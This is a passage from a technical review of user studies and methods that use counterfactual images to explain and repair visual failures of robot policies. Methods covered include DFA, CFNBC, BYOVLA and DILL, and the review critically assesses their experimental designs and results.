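Peng and colleagues first ran a pilot study on the VIMA tabletop. Five people each tried to pick out the relevant concepts in five tasks without seeing a counterfactual, and none did better than chance.

Two of the five participants listed too many concepts because they weren't sure how each one would affect the robot. In a task such as putting a flower on a pan, only the two objects' shapes mattered, but they also listed the colours. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the goal's colour but not its shape, because they didn't consider that the goal could have been something other than a pan.

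Both examples in the pilot concern what the task depends on, but Peng and colleagues treat the pilot as evidence that people struggle to identify why a policy fails. These are different questions, because a person could know exactly what the task requires without knowing that the policy fails on glass mugs. The pilot is more useful for describing two likely errors than for measuring how common they are.

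### Recognising what changed

The main study had 20 participants, of whom only 10% had worked with machine learning. Each completed 12 tasks: three in 2D Navigation, three in Minigrid (a set of rooms where the agent needs a key to reach its goal) and six in VIMA. Participants watched the policy fail and selected the concepts they thought responsible from a list, or "none" if they thought the cause wasn't listed. In every task, something had changed since the policy's training, which could be an object's colour or shape, a new distractor, or something not on the list, such as a new location.

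Participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactual demonstrations than without them in all three environments (p < .001). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the largest number of possible colours and shapes.

It is unclear whether the same people answered with and without counterfactuals. Peng and colleagues call the experiment between-subject, which would mean that each person answered in only one condition. But in the procedure they describe, each person answers after watching the failed run, then sees the counterfactual and answers the same questions again. The reported total of 240 responses doesn't resolve this, because 20 people answering 12 tasks twice would give 480.

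If everyone did answer twice, some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. A group that answered twice without seeing a counterfactual would have shown how much. The chi-squared test also treats the answers as independent, although each person gave at least 12. The benefit may well be real, but the p-values probably overstate how certain it is.

The comparison also made the answer easy to find. The failed scene and the counterfactual scene differed in the concept the researchers had changed, so participants only had to spot the difference and find it on the list. When the cause was not on the list, there was no counterfactual to show, which suggested that the answer was "none". Participants had also seen an example of each kind of change beforehand.

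The study shows that people can interpret a correct explanation, but not how they would handle a misleading one. The demonstrations for the search came from an oracle, a stand-in for the user that always demonstrates the desired behaviour. A real user's demonstration would be less exact, so the search might return a different edit or none.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* reports a more clearly controlled experiment, in which 70 people had to work out why a simulated robot failed to make coffee. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on knowing how to make coffee. Everyone watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing the scene in which the robot would have taken the right action.

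Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the researchers had changed | With generated images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
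| Blocked access to a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Each person was in only one group, so second attempts can't explain the difference. Extra time can't either, since both groups averaged about 3.6 minutes per scenario.

The hardest cause to find was the missing object that the recipe didn't need. Even with the images, only 10 of 37 people identified it. People seem reluctant to suspect an object that has no role in the task. This matters because a learned policy can come to depend on something irrelevant.

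The agents were also unusually easy to explain. The researchers trained each one in one fixed layout so that it would fail when something moved. The image generator was trained on the same layout, so its images could show participants how the room looked during training. A robot trained in hundreds of kitchens has no single expected scene, and a generated image of a kitchen might differ from the user's kitchen in many ways.

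### Deciding whether the concept should matter

After identifying a concept, DFA's users have to decide whether it matters to their goal. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving participants different goals. If the goal was "go to the blue object", for example, colour mattered, so a counterfactual with a red object was unsuitable. Participants correctly rejected such counterfactuals 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly when the goal made the same kind of concept irrelevant, so they were not accepting or rejecting everything.

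The other 21% of answers would cause trouble in a real home. If a user wrongly marks a concept as irrelevant, DFA trains the policy to ignore it. On the other hand, the researchers gave participants their goals in words. People at home would know their own preferences better, though they might never have had to put them into words.

### When a counterfactual misleads

Olson and colleagues tested whether 60 people could identify a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Participants played the game for five minutes, then watched one video of this agent and one of a normal agent. The two agents had almost equal scores. The researchers told participants that one agent had a malfunction, then asked them which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

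The participants then studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent, each with a counterfactual frame and a version with the differences highlighted. For every screenshot, they ticked the objects that the agent seemed to respond to. A chart showed the totals for each agent, and the participants answered the original two questions again.

Half the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw real frames chosen by the simpler method of finding the most similar recorded frame in which the agent acted differently.

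| Correct answers | Generated frames: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent was flawed | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| What it could not see | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

At the end, 27 of 30 people in the first group identified the flawed agent, compared with 14 of 30 in the second. A gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if the two kinds of frame were equally helpful. The second attempt and the chart of people's own answers can't explain the gap, because both groups had them. According to one passage of the paper, the real frames also helped people identify the flawed agent, but this contradicts the paper's results table, where correct answers fell from 19 to 14. That drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

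The real frames were perfectly realistic but not useful. They differed from the original screenshot in many ways, and some showed the flawed agent's ship in a new position, which hid the flaw. The generated frames never moved that ship. An engineer could cause the same confusion by explaining a robot's failure with a recording of a successful run from another day, because the lighting, the clutter and the mug's position might all have changed.

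The generated frames did not need to be perfect. In a separate realism test, Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between these frames and real ones. This is weak evidence that people found them equally realistic, because the ratings differed by almost a full point on the six-point scale. Frames from a stripped-down version of the generator scored about two points lower than the full version's.

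The flaw was well suited to the method. Participants knew that one agent was defective and had only four objects to consider, so they could succeed by noticing which object never changed. Olson and colleagues rejected several other flaws, some because people could spot them without help. They also doubled the usual λ for this agent to make the generator's changes more visible. A robot that fails on glass mugs can still see mugs, so its user would need to learn which property of the mug matters.

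### Understanding an agent and choosing one

Huber and colleagues gave people the harder task of understanding the strategies of three working Pacman agents. Participants recruited online saw five important moments from each agent's play and selected the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They could score one point per agent. The control group saw only the original frames. A second group also saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL, and a third also saw counterfactuals from the older method of Olson and colleagues.

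| Group | Recruited | After exclusions | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 30 | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 30 | 23 | 1.65 |

The group with GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older method (p = 0.038).

The unequal exclusions weaken this result. Huber and colleagues excluded people who wrote nonsense, finished much too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual. The last rule could not remove anyone from the control group, so the 23 people left in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more careful on average. But even if all seven excluded people had scored zero, that group's average would have been 1.27, still well above 0.80, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole difference.

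The benefit of the older method is less certain. Huber and colleagues expected it to mislead people, so they used a one-sided test of whether the control group did better, and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.953). They conclude that the older method improved understanding, but they did not test for an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is only weak evidence of a benefit.

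Despite the better understanding, neither kind of counterfactual significantly improved people's choices between agents. For each pair, participants said which agent they would want to play for them to score more points, and which to survive longer.

This may be because the most cautious agent had the lowest score. It avoided ghosts and survived for about 6,490 steps on average, but scored only 944 points. The other two survived for about 700 steps on average and scored 2,036 and 1,488. Someone who correctly recognised the first agent's caution could still expect it to score the most. Similarly, a buyer who knows that one robot fails on glass and another on dark tables still needs to know how often each situation will come up before choosing between them.

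### Trust and satisfaction

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helped them. All 60 participants in Olson and colleagues' study said the explanations were useful, including those in the group that got worse at identifying the flawed agent.

Huber and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. In the strategy task, the control group rated its satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the group that saw the older method's counterfactuals. The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents best but was not more satisfied than the control group either. A one-sided test for greater satisfaction gave a p-value of 0.996, which suggests that this group was less satisfied. Some participants complained about flaws in the images.

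In the coffee experiment, by contrast, the generated images increased satisfaction and trust and reduced the mental effort people reported. The increase in trust is hard to interpret as a benefit, because the agents had failed in all four scenarios. An owner needs to trust the robot in scenes it can handle and be wary in others, and a single trust score doesn't measure whether people make that distinction.

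Asking people to predict the robot's behaviour would be a more direct measure. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes such a study, in which people watch demonstrations of a robot's route and then take tests in environments they have not seen. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction test because earlier research had found that people predicted game agents' actions poorly even with explanations, sometimes worse than by guessing. Such a test may work better for a robot with a simple task. For example, people could be asked whether the robot will manage to pick up a particular mug.

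### Studies with physical robots

No participants in these experiments saw edited camera images from a physical robot. Some recent work on robot failures did not test explanations on people. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) measures how accurately its system explains failures, but leaves to future work whether people find the explanations helpful. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) aimed to test whether a policy's own predicted video helps identify a coming error. It used two vision-language models instead of the planned human annotators, and the models' labels were too unreliable to answer the question.

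A small experiment with a real Franka arm gives some support to the idea that watching a robot is not enough to find the cause of a failure. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught the arm to carry a mug across a table. The participants knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. The robot's earlier training had neglected one of these. Participants gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after the robot named the neglected aim in a sentence.

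Only the sentence improved what the robot learned, by about 2% of the possible range. Watching the robot produced no better results than no guidance. However, the sentence was always correct. In the main comparison, the learning program also gave extra weight to the named aim only in the sentence condition, so the improvement does not come purely from better demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues used words and no counterfactual images. Software could do the same once a search has found that changing a glass mug to ceramic restores success, by telling the user so in a sentence. Showing the pair of runs lets the user check the claim, but none of the image studies compared showing the runs with stating the result in words.

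Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, gave people a more demanding test using real household failures. They showed 24 participants four failures by a Stretch home robot that was trying to put a cup in a sink. Some versions of the display included only video or selected frames, and one added a language model's written account of the robot's actions. Participants had to type when the failure happened and why, without a list of possible causes. A test of restoring edits could use the same format. Participants would watch a physical robot miss a glass mug, then see the edited run and write down the cause in their own words.

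## How are the findings used to repair the policy?

If the household robot's owner confirms that a mug's material should make no difference, a program can create new training data from the owner's demonstration of fetching the glass mug. The program can change the mug's material in the recorded images and keep the recorded actions, because the same movements would fetch a ceramic or metal mug. It can then train the policy on the edited demonstration.

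### Reusing one demonstration

This is the adaptation phase of DFA. For each value v of the confirmed concept, the editor makes a copy of every image in the user's demonstration with the concept set to v. The program pairs each copy with the action the user took at that moment:

(s₀ with v, a₀), (s₁ with v, a₁), …, (s_T with v, a_T)

In VIMA, a single demonstration in which the object's colour is irrelevant becomes 81 demonstrations, one for each colour. The program then fine-tunes the policy by continuing to train the existing network on the new demonstrations. If the robot still fails, the user gives another demonstration and the process repeats.

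Peng and colleagues compared four ways of deciding which concept to vary:

- varying all concepts at random, with no human feedback
- feedback from people who saw only the failed run
- feedback from people who also saw a counterfactual
- perfect feedback, which always picks the right concept

They tested each fine-tuned policy on ten tasks that matched the user's goal, and found that more accurate feedback made fine-tuning more efficient. However, they did not train a policy on each participant's answers. They varied the correct concept as often as each group had identified it in the user study, and a random concept the rest of the time. The advantage of counterfactuals here therefore follows from their advantage in the user study and is only as certain as that result. The comparison covered only tasks in which the changed concept was irrelevant, so it does not show how much harm a user does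 by wrongly calling a concept irrelevant.

As in DFA's search, the edit must also leave the correct movement unchanged. An owner might be equally happy with a mug that has no handle, but the robot would learn from the copied actions to grip a handle that isn't there.

### Covering different kinds of error

D'urso and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Nuisance Behaviour Cloning (CFNBC), selects a few training examples from a large pool of candidates. To create each candidate, it takes a stretch of an existing demonstration and alters the lighting, colours, distractors or surfaces in the images, while keeping the original actions. It then measures the policy's action drift on every candidate.

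Choosing the candidates with the highest drift can waste training examples. Suppose three candidates make the arm veer left, with drifts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth makes the gripper close early, with a drift of 0.5. If only two can be used for training, choosing by highest drift yields two examples of veering left and leaves the gripper error unrepaired.

CFNBC avoids this by also recording what kind of error each candidate causes. For every number in the action, it calculates the average change, the spread of the changes, the average size and the largest size. An action in the cube-transfer task has 14 numbers, so this gives a list of 56 numbers, rᵢ, for candidate i. The similarity of two candidates is

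A(rᵢ, rⱼ) = exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical errors and approaches 0 as they become more different. The scale σ is the median distance between candidates. CFNBC then looks for the set R of at most K candidates that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ max_{j∈R} A(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The sum covers every candidate in the pool. Each contributes most when a member of R causes a similar error, and its weight wᵢ can increase with its drift. In the example, suppose that similarity is 1 for errors of the same kind and 0 otherwise, and that the weights equal the drifts. Two leftward errors then score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, while one leftward error and the gripper error score 2.9, so CFNBC chooses the second pair. It builds the set greedily, adding the candidate that raises the score most at each step.

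Fine-tuning then minimises the usual imitation loss on the original demonstrations plus 0.5 times the same loss on the selected examples. In early trials, weights above 0.5 on the second loss tended to make the policy worse in unchanged scenes.

The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The "unseen" column covers colours, shadow angles and distractors that were not in the candidate pool.

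| Task | Training examples added | Unchanged scene | All 22 altered conditions | Worst of the 22 | Unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | None | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| | 20 random | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 20 with highest drift | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| | 20 chosen by CFNBC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| | 500 random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cube stacking | None | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
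| | 30 random | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| | 30 with highest drift | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| | 30 chosen by CFNBC | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| | 500 random | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

With the same number of examples, CFNBC gave the best average in both tasks. But in the worst condition for cube stacking, it did slightly worse than the highest-drift rule, and both policies still failed about four times in five. D'urso and colleagues do not claim statistical significance with only three training runs.

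The repairs carried over only partly to unseen changes. In cube stacking, the three small sets gave similar results on these changes, and 500 random examples did better than any of them. CFNBC has to generate the altered images for the whole pool before it can measure drift, so an engineer with a simulator could simply train on many more of those images. The selection would be more useful if someone had to recreate each chosen scene with a real robot. D'urso and colleagues propose this use but have not tested it on hardware.

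They also tried responding to a diagnosis by adding examples of only the kind of change that causes trouble. With 30 examples of a single kind, the cube-stacking policy improved on that kind and sometimes on related ones. But whichever kind they chose, the policy still had a success rate of zero under at least one other condition. Similarly, an engineer who finds that glass mugs cause a failure and adds examples that vary only the mug's material could leave a weakness to lighting unfixed.

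### Collecting new demonstrations

Some weaknesses need new demonstrations because the correct movement changes. If the table is lower, for example, the old actions would stop the gripper above the object. Majumdar and colleagues used RoboART's predictions to choose the conditions in which to collect new demonstrations for their hybrid grasping policy. They chose the three with the worst predicted performance (blue lighting, a blue table background and a changed table height) and spent about an hour collecting roughly 100 demonstrations in each.

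During fine-tuning, 20% of each training batch came from the new data and 80% from the original 3,000 or so demonstrations, so each new demonstration appeared about 2.5 times as often as an old one. The success rate rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in the three chosen conditions, and by a factor of 2 to 5 under other lighting and background colours that the new data didn't cover. Performance in normal conditions also improved.

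These tests used a physical robot, which makes them more convincing than tests in simulation. But the improvement factors are large partly because the success rates started low. Doubling a 10% success rate, for example, would still leave the robot failing 80% of the time. The tests also didn't include a comparison policy trained on 300 extra demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the improvement may have come just from having more varied data.

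### Editing the images while the robot works

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and alters the images it receives. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced one such method, Bring Your Own VLA (BYOVLA). A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes images and a written instruction as input.

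At the start of a run, GPT-4o lists the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the instruction, and a segmentation model outlines them. BYOVLA then blurs each object, or adds random noise to each background area, and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes. For region r, the sensitivity is

Δ(r) = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖aₜᵏ(original) − aₜᵏ(perturbed)‖

where T is the number of actions the policy plans at once and K is the number of times the program samples the plan. In the experiments, only the gripper's change of position counted, so Δ is a distance. If it exceeds 2 millimetres for an object, an image editor removes the object from the picture. For a background area the threshold is 1 millimetre, and the program tries neutral colours until the sensitivity falls below it.

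Hancock and colleagues tested this on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Without distractors, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of runs. Distractors cut this rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot in every run without distractors and in 60% of runs with them. BYOVLA raised that 60% by 20 to 25 points, but with 15 runs per method this is three or four extra successes. GPT-4o often missed some of the distractors in that scene, such as the pan lids on the stove.

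Removing every irrelevant object worked less well with Octo than removing only those the policy was sensitive to. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training data contained clutter, so a completely cleared kitchen was unlike the scenes it was trained on. The checks and edits took about two seconds, plus up to three seconds for GPT-4o. Repeating them throughout the run did not help, but only the robot and the object it was handling moved in these scenes.

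BYOVLA can still erase the target if GPT-4o wrongly lists it as irrelevant and the policy is sensitive to it. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the instruction to determine which objects to protect. For "put spoon on towel", the system protects the spoon, the towel and the robot, and removes objects on a list of likely distractors. To avoid mistaking a spatula for the spoon, it compares the segmentation model's confidence in each label. If an object scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, the difference of −0.3 counts against identifying it as the spoon.

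In a simulator with 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, this raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%. Filling the gaps with a plain average colour instead of a realistic background lowered the success rate to 56.5%, so the quality of the edit made a large difference. The system takes about 4.9 seconds to prepare and then adds about 0.1 seconds to each step.

On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, the edits made performance worse. Moderate clutter slightly improved the unedited policies' success rates, perhaps because their training scenes were full of objects. Song and colleagues also suspect that some edits distorted the scene.

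A robot can still hit an object that has been erased from its image. BYOVLA assumes that distractors are never in the robot's way. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for robots that use a world model to choose between plans. The system erases unfamiliar objects, predicts the result of each plan, and then pastes the objects back into the predicted images at the correct depth. It rejects a plan if the gripper appears to pass through one of these objects, such as a pot. With this method, a real arm succeeded up to three times as often when unfamiliar distractors were present.

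A robot can also clear the table itself. In *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model compares about ten earlier runs to find which sets of objects the policy performed best with. It picks the largest of these sets that is present in the new scene, and the robot puts everything else in a bin. Across three real tasks and two policies, this raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points but added about 200 seconds to each run.

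The record of earlier runs was important. When Pangaonkar and colleagues asked a model to remove as few distractors as possible, without the rule for comparing sets of objects, it removed the cup needed for the task in 12 of 25 simulated cases.

### Teaching the policy to ignore too much

Unlike a run-time edit, which affects only one run, fine-tuning changes the policy permanently and can teach it to ignore something useful. When a robot lifts a mug, for example, the size of the gap between the mug and its shadow helps show how high the mug is. An engineer might try to make the policy less sensitive to lighting by training it on images with shadows in random places, paired with the original actions. In those images the gap is unrelated to the mug's height, so the policy learns to ignore it. The policy may then work well under a new lamp but release the mug too high above the table.

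D'urso and colleagues warn that shadows and surface textures may be irrelevant at one moment and show an object's position at another. In their experiments, CFNBC did not lower success in unchanged scenes, so the policies had not lost anything they regularly needed there. But a policy could still lose a cue that matters only in rare situations without lowering that success rate.

Asking the user, as DFA does, gives some protection, but participants accepted about a fifth of the counterfactuals that did not fit their goal. The question also works better for goals than for visual cues. An owner can say whether the colour of a mug matters, but few would know that the robot judges height from a shadow.

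Another safeguard is to restrict the edits. D'urso and colleagues set up their changes by hand so that the recorded actions remained correct, and they advise filtering out any change that might make those actions wrong. A sensitivity threshold like BYOVLA's can't replace that judgement, because a large change in the action shows that the policy uses the edited region, but the policy may be right to use it.

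Training can also include changes that the policy should respond to. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, do this with a method called PAIR-VLA. For each image o, they create one version, o_same, with the distractors removed and a different background, and another, o_moved, with the target object in a new position. They add two terms to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy through practice:

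α KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o_same)) − β min(c, KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o_moved)))

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training minimises the total, which the first term raises if the policy responds differently to the new background. The second term lowers the total if the policy responds differently to the moved object, up to a limit c. The second term doesn't specify which action is right, so the policy still has to learn that from the rewards for completing the task.

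The table shows simulated success rates for π0.5 under changes not used in training.

| Training | Table texture | Lighting | Target position and rotation | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO only | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| With the "ignore" term | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| With the "respond" term | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| With both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

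The "ignore" term alone raised success by more than 11 points when the target moved, which suggests that learning to ignore the background did not make the policy less responsive to the target. The edited images also lacked the target's shadow on the table, because the replacement background came from a scene without objects. Success rose anyway, so ignoring such shadows did no visible harm in this task, but it might in one that depends on judging height from a single camera. Peng, Fu and colleagues relied on exact object outlines from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

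### Training the representation instead

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead, or DILL, a method meant to separate useful information from incidental appearance before the policy chooses an action. The method first trains two encoders on short video clips. One learns to give similar outputs for the same clip when the viewpoint, background, camera or image quality changes. The other learns to give similar outputs for different clips that share those conditions. A further loss discourages the two encoders from carrying the same information.

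The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few moments of the task and uses this prediction to choose its action. A second loss discourages the policy's description of the current scene from containing the information the second encoder captures. The encoders are not needed once the policy is in use.

To test whether policies falsely associate a view with a group of tasks, Kim and colleagues trained them on one group seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then tested them with the views swapped. An ordinary policy never completed the requested task, and in 73% of runs it did a task from the group it had seen from that view in training. DILL completed the requested task in 58% of runs and did a task from the other group in 5%.

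DILL also averaged a 69.1% success rate on LIBERO-Plus under changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise. A policy trained on the same altered data without DILL's extra losses averaged 38.2%, though the two were almost equal in the original scenes. This suggests that training a policy on more varied images is not always enough to make it cope with such changes. However, OpenVLA-OFT did better than DILL with new lighting and backgrounds, and succeeded in 95.3% of runs in the original scenes, compared with 81.6% for DILL.

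On a physical robot, DILL succeeded in 82.0% of runs with disturbances its encoders had not been trained to ignore, such as cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in front of the camera. The ordinary policy succeeded in 64.0%.

DILL requires much more work than repairing one diagnosed fault, since the encoders learned from more than 157,000 recorded runs. Its designers must also make the central decision of which changes count as incidental. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the same background pattern may mislead a policy in one setting and help it in another, and that making a policy too insensitive to appearance can remove information it needs. Their shadow test measures whether the robot can work despite an irrelevant shadow. A test for the opposite error, ignoring a useful shadow, would use a task in which the shadow is the best evidence of an object's height, and compare the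 policy's success before and after training.
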